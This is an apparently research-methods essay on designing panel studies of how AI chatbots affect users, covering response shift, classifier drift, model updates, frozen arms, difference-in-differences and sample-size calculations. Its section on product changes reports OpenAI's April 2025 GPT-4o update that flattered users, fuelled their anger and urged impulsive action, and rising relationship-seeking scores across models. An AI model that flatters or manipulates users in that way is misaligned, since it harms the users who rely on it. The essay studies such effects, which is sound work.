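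Response shift can happen in three ways. In *recalibration*, a person's standard changes. Someone who rates their back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after the much worse pain of a kidney stone. In *reprioritisation*, some parts of what is being rated come to matter more, as when friendships become more important than physical fitness to someone disabled in a car crash. In *reconceptualisation*, people redefine what they are rating. After a depression, for example, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

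All three could affect the bookkeeper's answer to "I am good at my work". She may recalibrate by comparing her speed with the assistant's, which would lower her rating. If she now cares more about advising clients than about adding up columns, her rating will depend on how well she advises them. She may also redefine "my work" to include what the assistant does for her, and so rate herself higher than before. Anthropic suspects that some Claude users redefine their own abilities in this way.

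In *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) compare 11 ways of detecting response shift and conclude that none is best. One is the measurement model above, in which a changed intercept suggests recalibration, a changed loading suggests reprioritisation, and an item that starts or stops reflecting the trait suggests reconceptualisation.

Another common method is the *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end of the study. Suppose bookkeepers rated themselves 4.0 in January and 3.8 in July, and in July also gave their January selves 3.5. The observed change splits into two parts:

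$$3.8-4.0=(3.8-3.5)+(3.5-4.0)=0.3-0.5$$

By their July standard they have improved by 0.3, but that standard is stricter, which lowered their rating by 0.5. The then-test relies on memory, however. People who assume that six months with an AI must have made them better may remember January as worse than it was, and the test would show an improvement that never happened.

Researchers can also ask participants at each wave to rate the same fictional person, described in a *vignette*. For example, bookkeepers might rate a colleague who closes the monthly accounts in two days. If their average rating falls from 4.2 in January to 3.7 in July, their standards have probably risen, because the description has not changed. A vignette can reveal a shift that affects every item on a scale, but only if people judge the colleague as they judge themselves. For skills, a test taken without AI avoids the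 problem of shifting standards.

Shifts large enough to matter seem fairly common. In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) found that 130 of 150 studies had detected some response shift, though in only 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. Recalibration was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. That is probably too high for an average question, because the reviewers could calculate sizes for only 1,130 effects, and researchers had detected a shift in nearly half of those, a much higher share than overall. Illness may also change people's standards more than a chatbot does. But recalibration half as large would still match or exceed the effect on loneliness in the two-week trial of giving up AI.

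Random assignment does not remove the problem if the treatment changes people's standards. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of 155 people that compared antidepressants with psychotherapy. Recalibration made patients' improvement look smaller than it was, and patients who received psychotherapy recalibrated more. A trial that gives half its bookkeepers an AI assistant could have the same problem, because only that half would start comparing themselves with the assistant. Both groups should therefore rate the vignettes.

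### What people mean by "AI"

The meaning of "AI" has very probably shifted too. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a survey question about AI might have made people think of robots or self-driving cars, whereas many now think of a chatbot. Suppose 30% of people approve of robots, 60% approve of chatbots, and nobody changes their mind about either. If the share who think of chatbots rather than robots when they read "AI" rises from 20% to 80%, approval of "AI" will rise from 36% to 54%.

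Naming a product avoids this problem, but products go out of date. Gnambs and colleagues chose to ask about AI in general partly for that reason, and gave respondents a definition first. A definition helps, but people will still think of whatever examples they know. Researchers running a long panel could ask about AI in general and about a few fixed uses, such as software that writes letters, and also ask what people had in mind. If approval of "AI" rises while approval of each use stays level, respondents probably mean something different by the word than they did before.

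### When researchers change the question

Researchers themselves sometimes change a measure between waves, often for good reasons. In the first wave of *Living with AI Companions*, Character.AI users chose companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity as their main purpose. Their answers suggested that many had several purposes, so in the second wave they rated each purpose separately.

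The new question, which asks users to rate each purpose instead of choosing one, is better, but researchers can't measure change by comparing its answers directly with the old ones. Someone who used the chatbots about equally for fun and for company in both years might have chosen "entertainment" the first time and rated both purposes highly a year later. An analyst who treated the two questions as equivalent would wrongly conclude that this user had started seeking company.

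The study had a partial safeguard because it also asked people at both waves to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the two measures are not interchangeable. People who chose companionship as their main purpose at the first wave went on to use the chatbots more intensively (p = 0.003), but there was no clear sign of this among people whose keywords suggested companionship (p = 0.465).

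Researchers who want to improve a question midway through a study should also ask the old version for at least one wave. If they worry that one version will influence answers to the other, they can give each version to a random half of the panel. The difference between the halves then shows how much of any apparent change comes from the new wording.

### When a language model does the measuring

In the Character.AI study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sorted the keywords into categories. Companies use similar classifiers to look for flattery, dependence or distress in millions of conversations. Like a questionnaire, a classifier can lose measurement invariance.

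Let $p$ be the true share of conversations that show dependence, $s$ the share of these that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. The reported share is

$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

In the following example, the true share is always 5%:

| Conversations | Caught ($s$) | False alarms ($f$) | Reported share ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first wave, old classifier | 80% | 2% | 5.9% |
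| Group A, second wave, new classifier | 90% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Group B, first wave, old classifier | 80% | 6% | 9.7% |

The new version makes dependence in group A appear to rise by two-fifths. Group B appears far more dependent than group A because the classifier raises more false alarms about group B. This could happen if group B's members write in a dialect whose ordinary expressions the classifier mistakes for distress. When the behaviour is rare, even a small difference in the false-alarm rate can outweigh a real difference between groups.

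Researchers can remove the false trend by keeping the old conversations and running the new classifier on every wave. This may be impossible when a company deletes conversations after a short time. The company should then run both classifiers on the same current conversations before retiring the old one, and publish the difference in results.

Re-scoring does not remove the false gap between groups, because the new version may make the same mistakes about group B. Nor does it help if users' language changes and an unchanged classifier becomes less accurate. For these problems, people have to read a sample of conversations from each group at each wave. Their judgements give estimates of $s$ and $f$, from which researchers can recover the true share:

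$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For group B this gives (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.05, as it should.

The samples need to be fairly large. The Character.AI researchers had two people code 30 responses, and GPT-5-mini matched them on all four categories 85% of the time. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%, and the researchers could not tell whether accuracy was the same at both waves or for men and women. In the example above, 400 randomly chosen conversations from one group would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within a couple of percentage points, but only about 20 of them would really show dependence. Researchers should therefore read extra conversations that the classifier flagged, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

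The human readers' standards can also shift. Readers should know the dialects they are reading. They should also receive conversations from different waves in mixed order and without dates, because a reader who grows stricter over the year could otherwise create the same false trend as a new classifier.

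## AI systems that change during the study

Shuffling old and new conversations helps keep the readers' standards steady, but the assistant in those conversations has probably changed too. Suppose a woman tells a panel survey in January and again in December that she uses ChatGPT for an hour a day. Her answers are the same, but the treatment being studied may have changed in several ways. OpenAI may have replaced the model, given it a memory of her earlier conversations, added a new voice and tightened its rules on medical advice. She may have moved to a free plan with a weaker model after a price rise. She may also have started taking her work questions to Claude and using ChatGPT only for questions about her marriage.

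*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes, made between February 2023 and May 2026, to 19 products that people use for company. It classifies only four as a new model behind the same companion. Eleven removed a service, character or model, seven limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could see, and five narrowed what they could talk about. For example, ChatGPT began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen.

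Even a single survey wave can cover several versions of an AI system. The year-long panel in *Living with AI Companions* collected answers over about 20 months, from September 2024 to May 2026, so participants in the same wave may have been describing different versions of Character.AI.

### Experience or updates?

Comparing several sign-up cohorts can separate growing experience from a changing product when satisfaction drops suddenly, but not when everything changes steadily, as in these average ratings:

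| Signed up in | Rating in March | Rating in April | Rating in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| April | – | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| May | – | – | 4.0 |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. People may become 0.1 points more satisfied with each month of practice. Alternatively, practice may make no difference, while updates raise satisfaction by 0.1 points a month and each month's newcomers rate the same product 0.1 points lower than the previous month's would, because the keenest people signed up first.

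Demographers call this the *age–period–cohort problem*. For a product, "age" is the time since someone signed up ($a$), the period is the calendar date ($p$) and the cohort is the sign-up date ($c$). Because $p=a+c$, a model with a straight-line effect of each,

$$y=\alpha a+\pi p+\gamma c$$

makes exactly the same predictions as

$$y=(\alpha+k)a+(\pi-k)p+(\gamma+k)c$$

for any number $k$. Surveying more people does not help. Researchers need either a date on which the product changed abruptly or some control over who gets the changes.

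*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses an abrupt change, ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to test whether AI altered people's practice habits. It follows 1,712 people who were practising for rated competitions both before and after the release. They did not shift towards the habits that the paper associates with AI. If the release had changed everyone's habits, theirs should have changed too, so the habits look like a feature of people who learned with AI from the start. But established competitors may have taken up ChatGPT gradually, which would make a shift in their habits harder to detect around a single date.

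### How much the products change

These changes matter because successive versions can behave differently. Kirk and colleagues kept one model fixed throughout their steering trial, but they also gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior towards the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (plausible range 0.69 to 1.21), so participants who switch to new models as they are released could see a change of about one point during a year-long panel.

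That trend describes the market as a whole, and a single product can move the other way. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) notes that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, was reportedly colder and less flattering. Researchers therefore can't assume that every product grows warmer by a point a year.

An AI system can also change sharply while keeping the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI had made five major updates to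 GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

Someone surveyed on 26 April and someone surveyed on 30 April would both have said they used GPT-4o, but they would have been describing different versions of it. Researchers could not have planned for this because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently.

Some users grieve when a chatbot changes. Boles reports on research in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before a major update to each chatbot with the 30 days after. Replika's update abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. ChatGPT's update was the switch to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance.

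| Share of posts | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative, after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioning mental health, among posts about losing the chatbot | About 20% | About 15% |

These figures are shares of posts rather than people. If Replika's other users kept posting as before, the number of negative posts must have roughly quadrupled to produce that rise, and many of them may have come from people who normally read without posting. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users are more likely than most to be heavy users, and that words such as "depressed" are not a clinical assessment. A panel could have shown how many ordinary users were upset and for how long.

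Do and colleagues examined 19 changes using 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used three other Reddit communities, including one about films, as controls for wider events. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% immediately after a change (plausible range 0% to 21%), and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 12% (−1% to 25%). Even these estimates are probably too high for a typical update, because they included only changes that had provoked documented complaints, apart from cases where people lost access completely.

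The odds of a post expressing stress rose by about 6%, then declined by roughly 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the rise would disappear in about two weeks. Researchers using a panel with waves three months apart could miss such a reaction, or mistake it for a lasting one if a wave came soon after an update.

### Recording and testing each version

At a minimum, researchers should record the date, model, plan and settings of every session. Some don't even record the model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found eight studies that identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or a language model. Participants often can't see which version they have, so researchers need company records or a browser extension, both of which carry privacy risks.

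A company can change how it runs a model without renaming it, so even an exact version name doesn't guarantee the same behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the same named version of a model in June and August. At a low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering 59% of the time in June and never in August. The possibility of such changes is one reason *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the configuration and date as well as the version.

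Researchers can run a fixed set of test conversations on each version of a system to learn how its behaviour changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had twenty models released between February and November 2026 review the same submissions to an AI conference, and found that the verdicts drifted between versions.

In a panel study, the test conversations should represent each user group. A set for the bookkeepers might include one who has savings and one who says she needs a steady income. Members of each group should write or check the conversations so that the dialect and worries are realistic. Because a model's replies vary, researchers should run each conversation many times before scoring the replies for qualities such as flattery and accuracy. If a new version flatters lonely users more but treats everyone else as before, researchers will know before any survey answers arrive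 that the groups are receiving different treatments.

This takes fairly few resources, but researchers have to do it promptly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available by mid-August, about two months after its measurements. Researchers should also keep the full replies so they can rescore them later.

A test set detects only what its designers thought to look for. OpenAI's results on its standard tests of the April update looked good, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. Researchers can add new conversations over time, as long as they keep running the old ones. Scripted conversations also lack the months of shared history that a real user's assistant may draw on.

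### Keeping some people on the old version

Researchers can separate the effect of updates from other changes over the year by randomly assigning some participants to a *frozen arm*, whose members keep the version they started with while everyone else receives updates. Suppose that satisfaction starts at 4.0 in both arms, and after a year it is 3.9 in the frozen arm and 4.2 in the updated arm. The fall of 0.1 in the frozen arm reflects growing experience, the season and whatever else changed. The final difference of 0.3 between the arms is the effect of the updates, since chance decided who received them.

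Companies rarely want to keep a model frozen for long. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, explains that old models are costly to maintain and that firms dislike withholding a better product. Some participants will leave or use a newer chatbot elsewhere, and others may lower their ratings of the unchanged model because they have heard about better ones. If the frozen version turns out to have a dangerous fault, researchers will have to move participants off it.

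Independent researchers can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a known version of such a model is fixed by definition. But researchers have to run the model themselves and build an app around it, and the app will probably lack some features of a commercial product.

Another option is a model that a company still offers to programmers after removing it from its main app. GPT-4o was available this way in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But the company can withdraw such a model or change how it runs during the study.

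### Using releases and withdrawals as experiments

Companies often release a feature in one place before another. Suppose an assistant gains a voice mode in Canada in March, but not in the UK until the autumn. A panel measures dependence on the assistant, from 1 to 5, in both countries:

| Country | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| UK | 2.1 | 2.3 | +0.2 |

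The Canadian rise of 0.5 includes anything else that changed that spring. The gap of 0.6 between the countries in May includes a difference that already existed in February. A *difference-in-differences* analysis removes both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

$$(2.9-2.4)-(2.3-2.1)=0.3$$

This is the effect of offering voice mode to Canadians if dependence in Canada would otherwise have risen by 0.2, as it did in the UK. The countries may start at different levels, but without the new feature their trends must be parallel. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in Canada, but they can check whether dependence followed parallel trends in earlier waves. They can also report how the estimate would change if the trends were not quite parallel. If Canada's own trend might have differed from the UK's by up to 0.1, the effect lies between 0.2 and 0.4 before allowing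 for sampling error, and surveying more people would not narrow that range.

Researchers can also compare countries to estimate how a new feature changes the gap between user groups. Suppose the gap in dependence between lonely users and others widened by 0.4 in Canada, which had voice mode, and by 0.1 in the UK, which did not. If the gap would otherwise have grown equally in both countries, voice mode widened it by 0.3.

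Change.org released an AI writing tool region by region, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the staggered release dates to study the tool's effects. The tool changed how petitions read, but they were no more successful.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can also serve as an experiment. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used a weaker Claude model and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 4.3.

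Hua tested the parallel-trends assumption by comparing the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5's release, since nobody had the model in either period. The gap between the two groups differed by 2.6 points between these periods (plausible range for the change −6.2 to 1.1). This difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the estimated effect, so diverging trends could have hidden a real benefit or created a false one. Success rates also had little room to rise, because over 90% of the programmers' changes already succeeded. When access returned, only 27% of their changes named Fable 5, so the result reflects access to the model more than use of it. Version records also limited the study, because only about 1% of the accepted code changes made with Anthropic's programming tool named the model in a form Hua could use.

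When everyone receives an update on the same day, researchers have no comparison group. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used the dates of GPT updates to study whether they reduced the diversity of heavy users' ideas. All six estimates pointed to a reduction, but only two were statistically significant. Launches also tend to coincide with advertising and press coverage, as Tribbia notes, so a change on launch day may not come from the model.

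Tribbia's alternative is to compare people whom the same update affects to different degrees. Let $w_{ic}$ be the share of person $i$'s use that went to task $c$ before the update, and $q_{cv}$ the score of version $v$ on that task. The person's exposure is

$$Q_{iv}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{cv}$$

Researchers could score each version of the AI system on a fixed test set. If an update raises the flattery score by two points in conversations about relationships and not at all elsewhere, exposure rises by 1.5 points for someone whose use is 75% about relationships, and by 0.2 points for someone whose use is 10% about them. Researchers must calculate these percentages from use before the update, since people may change what they use the product for in response to it.

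In simulated data, this method recovered 81–88% of a known effect, compared with 62% when the shares came from current use. The method assumes that, without the update, people who discuss relationships with a chatbot would have changed in the same way as similar people who use it for programming. A simulation can't show whether that is true of real users.

Researchers running a panel study can prepare for unannounced updates by spreading each wave's invitations at random over several weeks. If an update arrives partway through, they can compare people invited before it with those invited after. They should group people by invitation date rather than response date, because unhappy people may take longer to reply. This method costs almost nothing, but it captures only immediate reactions.

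### Switching on one feature at random

A company doesn't need to assume parallel trends if it gives a feature to randomly chosen users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests that each use a new random sample, with groups that differ only in the change under study. Kirk and colleagues randomised whether their model had memory of earlier conversations, and found that it made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people thought the model was.

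The results of such tests can't be combined to give the total effect of a year's updates. The Copilot researchers decline to multiply their successive results together, because the tests used different people, comparison groups and durations. Changes can also interact. OpenAI suspects that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together made it sycophantic. Measuring the total effect requires a frozen arm, in which the same people receive none of the changes.

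Random assignment also can't make up for measuring the wrong outcome. Before releasing the April update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

### One model or an evolving service

Researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate. Let $Y_i(v_1,\dots,v_{12})$ be person $i$'s outcome after a year in which they used version $v_t$ in month $t$, with 0 meaning no use. The effects of a single model and of the service as it evolves are the averages of

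$$Y_i(v,\dots,v)-Y_i(0,\dots,0)$$

$$Y_i(v_1,\dots,v_{12})-Y_i(0,\dots,0)$$

Estimating the effect of one fixed model gives developers a clearer idea of what caused a result, because every group receives the same version. If the model is open-weight, other researchers can also repeat the study. But hardly anyone uses the same version of a chatbot for a year. The effect of the whole service, including its updates, is closer to what users and regulators want to know, since it reflects the company's decisions about what to update and when. However, that estimate applies to one sequence of versions that will never recur, and an average over the year may hide a week in which the service caused harm.

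The usual objection to studying a single model is that the results come too late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and scheduled its final shutdown in ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. If a study had started at launch and spent three months recruiting, twelve following participants and six publishing, its results would have appeared in the month the model was due to be shut down.

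Findings about a quality such as flattery can still apply after the model studied has been replaced. If a trial shows that each extra point of flattery on a fixed test set raises users' dependence by 0.1 points, developers can score their next model on the same test set and predict the effect before release. This assumes that a point of flattery has the same effect when it comes from a more capable model, which researchers would need to check in later waves.

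To learn whether a product still serves each group of its users, it is better to study mainly the service as it changes. Recording version changes and running a fixed test set add little to the cost. Keeping some participants on a frozen version is worth the extra expense when someone has to decide whether the updates themselves are causing the harm.

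## Choosing groups, sample size and timing

Suppose researchers in the UK have the money, and the developer's cooperation, for one two-year study of a general-purpose assistant. They want to know whether its flattery makes people lonelier, and whether it does more harm to those who were lonely to begin with. They might settle on this design:

| Choice | Design |
|---|---|
| Participants | 20,000 adults who already use the assistant, half of them from the loneliest quarter of its users |
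| Random assignment | Half of each group keeps the ordinary assistant, and half gets the same assistant with less flattery |
| Surveys | At the start and after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
| Daily surveys | A week at a time, for 2,000 members chosen at random |
| Main outcome | Loneliness after 24 months |
| Main comparison | The effect among lonely users minus the effect among the rest |

All participants keep an assistant because hardly anyone would go without one for two years. They also receive the developer's updates, so the trial tests the effects of flattery in a service that keeps changing. Nobody gets a more flattering assistant than the one already on sale, so the trial is easier to defend than one that adds flattery.

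### Groups with a reason behind them

Researchers who record age, sex, language, income and health can compare dozens of groups, and some will differ by chance. They should write down beforehand which groups they expect to differ, in which direction and why. Here the prediction is that making a chatbot less flattering helps lonely users more than others, because they have fewer friends to contradict a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

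Some evidence supports comparing users by loneliness and social ties. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use helped explain it. They sorted users into seven profiles. Users in some profiles seemed to gain social confidence, while those in others risked further isolation. This is a reason to run the comparison, but the findings shouldn't be relied on alone, because a single survey can't show who will change.

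The researchers might add two secondary comparisons. One is between people new to their occupation and experienced workers, because newcomers may gain skills from using an assistant while experienced workers lose them, as Anthropic suspected of programmers. The other is between people who use the assistant mainly in English and those who use it mainly in Urdu or Polish, because the two groups may react differently to a change in the assistant's manner that its developer tested in English.

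Only a quarter of a random sample would come from the loneliest quarter of users, so the researchers oversample this group. They give a short loneliness questionnaire to about 40,000 users, then invite everyone in that quarter and a random third of the rest. When they estimate the effect on users in general, they give each lonely member less weight to correct for the oversampling. The weighting makes 8,000 answers about as informative as 6,400, which is a small loss.

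Recruitment needs more care than most AI trials have taken. Kirk and colleagues recruited UK adults through Prolific and matched them to the census on age, gender and race, but everyone in such a sample still reads English comfortably and takes online surveys for money. A two-year study could instead write to people at randomly chosen addresses, in several languages, and offer interviews by phone. This will yield too few speakers of the rarer languages. Researchers can find more through advice centres and community groups, but should report these volunteers' results separately because nobody knows whom they represent.

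Members of each group should also help choose the outcomes. The bookkeepers without savings would have said that a steady income mattered to them, which a study of average pay would have missed. Urdu speakers might care most about whether the council answers the letters an assistant writes for them. Each group can add its own outcome, but comparing groups requires a shared one.

### What it costs to compare two groups

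Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome and $N$ the number of people who answer the final survey, half of them in each arm. The difference between the arms' averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that four results in five land beyond it. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations therefore requires

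$$0.10=2.8\times\frac{2}{\sqrt N},\qquad N\approx3{,}100$$

Now let a share $q$ of the participants be lonely. The effect among them rests on only $qN$ people and the effect among the rest on $(1-q)N$, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{qN}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{(1-q)N}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,q(1-q)}}$$

With equal groups, this is $4\sigma/\sqrt N$, twice the earlier error. Halving an error requires four times as many people, so detecting a difference of 0.10 between the groups' effects requires about 12,500 people. If lonely users make up 10% of the sample, it requires about 35,000.

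Even these figures may be too low, because the difference in effect between groups is often smaller than the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) covers the case where the difference is half the overall effect. For example, less flattery might reduce loneliness by 0.125 among lonely users and 0.075 among others. The overall effect is still 0.10, but the difference is 0.05, and detecting it would take about 50,000 people. A trial of 3,100 would have a 10% chance of detecting that difference, and the estimates that did reach significance would on average be more than three times too large.

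Measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it reduces the number of participants needed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of $r$, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by $1-r^2$. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the plausible range for emotional health was about half as wide as the number of participants alone would give, which suggests a correlation of around 0.87 over four weeks. People change more over two years, so 0.6 is a safer guess here, which would cut the required sample by 36%.

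Dropout further increases the sample size needed. If 80% of the remaining participants respond at each of the four follow-ups, $0.8^4=41\%$ are left at the end.

| What the trial should detect | Final answers needed | After adjusting for starting scores | People to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overall effect of 0.10 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 4,900 |
| A difference of 0.10 between two equal groups' effects | 12,500 | 8,000 | 19,600 |
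| The same difference when one group is 10% of the sample | 35,000 | 22,300 | 54,400 |

The figure of 20,000 recruits comes from the middle row. If the researchers could keep 90% of participants at each follow-up, they would need to recruit only 12,200, so methods for keeping people in the study may save more money than they cost.

Studies also need a larger sample when participants use rival assistants. If outside use reduces a difference from 0.10 to 0.08, the required sample grows by more than half.

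### Is 0.10 a realistic effect?

Researchers often take the expected effect from a pilot study, which is usually a mistake. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 200-patient pilot in which a treatment seems to raise survival by four percentage points, with a standard error of four points. If the true gain is one point, a trial planned around the pilot will be a sixteenth of the size it should be. Published results are no more reliable for this purpose, because journals favour large and significant ones.

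They suggest starting from individuals. Researchers first estimate the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended, $X$. In practice, effects might range from nothing to $X$, with an average of $X/2$. Some people will not be affected at all, and Gelman and colleagues suggest half as a default for direct interventions in medicine and social science. The average effect is then

$$0.5\times\frac{X}{2}=\frac{X}{4}$$

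An average effect of 0.10 therefore implies that less flattery reduces loneliness by 0.40 standard deviations when it works as intended. That would move someone from the middle of the population to a point where about 66% of people are lonelier, which is a lot to expect from a change in tone. A difference of 0.10 between groups is even less plausible, since it would require effects of roughly 0.15 among lonely users and 0.05 among the rest.

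The researchers could raise the average by leaving out people who use the assistant only for spreadsheets, but their answer would then apply to fewer users. Gelman and colleagues tried the exercise on three researchers planning studies, and one of them said it might affect whom to include.

If the true difference is 0.05, the 20,000-person study has only a 29% chance of detecting it. The study may still be worth running, because it would estimate the difference to within about 0.07. From a result near zero, the developer could conclude that the AI's flattery does not harm lonely users much more than other users.

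### Significant in one group but not in the other

A researcher who can't afford the comparison may be tempted to test each group separately. Suppose that less flattery reduces loneliness by 0.25 among lonely users and 0.10 among the rest, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first result is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. The difference between them is 0.15, with a standard error of

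$$\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}\approx0.14$$

so it is barely larger than its own error. These are the numbers, on a different scale, from *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post on how often researchers make this mistake. Another post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that the mistake is possible even when the p-values look worlds apart. If two identical experiments give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, their results do not differ significantly (p = 0.28).

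Such false contrasts are very common. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect and researchers split it into two equal groups that benefit equally, each group has about a 51% chance of a significant result. Half the time, exactly one group will show a "significant" effect. The researchers should test the difference between the groups and publish it with its plausible range, whatever the separate results are.

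Testing more groups raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent tests at the 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 34%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Other methods control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of significant results that are false positives. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, apply both approaches to a childcare programme for premature babies at eight sites. Seven sites show a significant benefit without correction, six with control of the false discovery rate and five with Bonferroni.

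The two-year study has one main comparison, between lonely users and the rest, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Treating all three planned comparisons as main ones, with a Bonferroni correction, would require a third more people. The study can avoid that increase by treating the other two as secondary and controlling the false discovery rate, as Kirk and colleagues did across their many outcomes.

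### Many intersecting groups

A developer may also want to know about lonely young people who use the assistant in Urdu and left school at 16. Dividing the sample by two levels of loneliness, three age bands, two kinds of language and two levels of education gives 24 groups, some of them very small. Estimating each group separately gives very noisy estimates for the smallest ones, while using one average for all of them hides any differences.

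*Partial pooling* is a compromise in which a multilevel model pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are fewest people. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, write the estimate for group $j$ as

$$R_j\,\bar y_j+(1-R_j)\,\bar y,\qquad R_j=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/n_j}$$

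Here $\bar y_j$ is the group's own average, $\bar y$ is the overall average, and $n_j$ is the number of people in the group. $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation among people within a group.

Let $\sigma_u=0.2$ and $\sigma_e=1$, and suppose a group's members are on average 0.7 points lonelier than everyone else. If the group has 400 members, $R_j=0.94$ and the model's estimate of the gap is 0.66. If it has ten, $R_j=0.29$ and the estimate is 0.20. The lower estimate is reasonable because ten unusually lonely people could easily be a coincidence.

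Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that multilevel models make most corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. They simulated coaching programmes at eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. With ordinary tests, 7% of the comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. A developer using such a model would find fewer significant differences but could rely on a larger share of them.

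Partial pooling can also hide harm. If ten Urdu speakers really are 0.7 points lonelier, the model's estimate is still 0.20. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest groups all belong to the same minority, since the model's estimates will then be cautious for the people most often overlooked. Including language as a predictor helps, because the model then pulls estimates for small Urdu-speaking groups towards what is typical of Urdu speakers of their age and education, but recruiting more Urdu speakers helps more. Evans and colleagues cite simulations that gave accurate results with about ten people per group, but say that researchers don't yet know how far this generalises. *Understanding unequal ageing* summarises a dispute over what such models can show about disadvantage.

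Estimating a trial's *effect* in each group is much harder than estimating an average, because only half the group is in each arm. With 8,000 final answers, the 24 groups would have about 333 people each. If the true effects varied between groups with a standard deviation of 0.05, $R_j$ would be about 0.25 even after adjusting for starting scores. The model would therefore shrink each group's estimated departure from the average effect by three-quarters. The study could roughly estimate how much the effects vary, but it could not identify which of the 24 groups fares worst.

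### When to ask

In an observational panel, a temporary rise in chatbot use may affect loneliness more and more for a while, until the effect fades. Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, calculate when it peaks. Let $i$ be the share of a change in use that carries over from one month to the next, and $d$ the same share for loneliness. If use affects loneliness but not the reverse, the effect is largest after

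$$\tau=\frac{\ln(\ln i/\ln d)}{\ln(d/i)}$$

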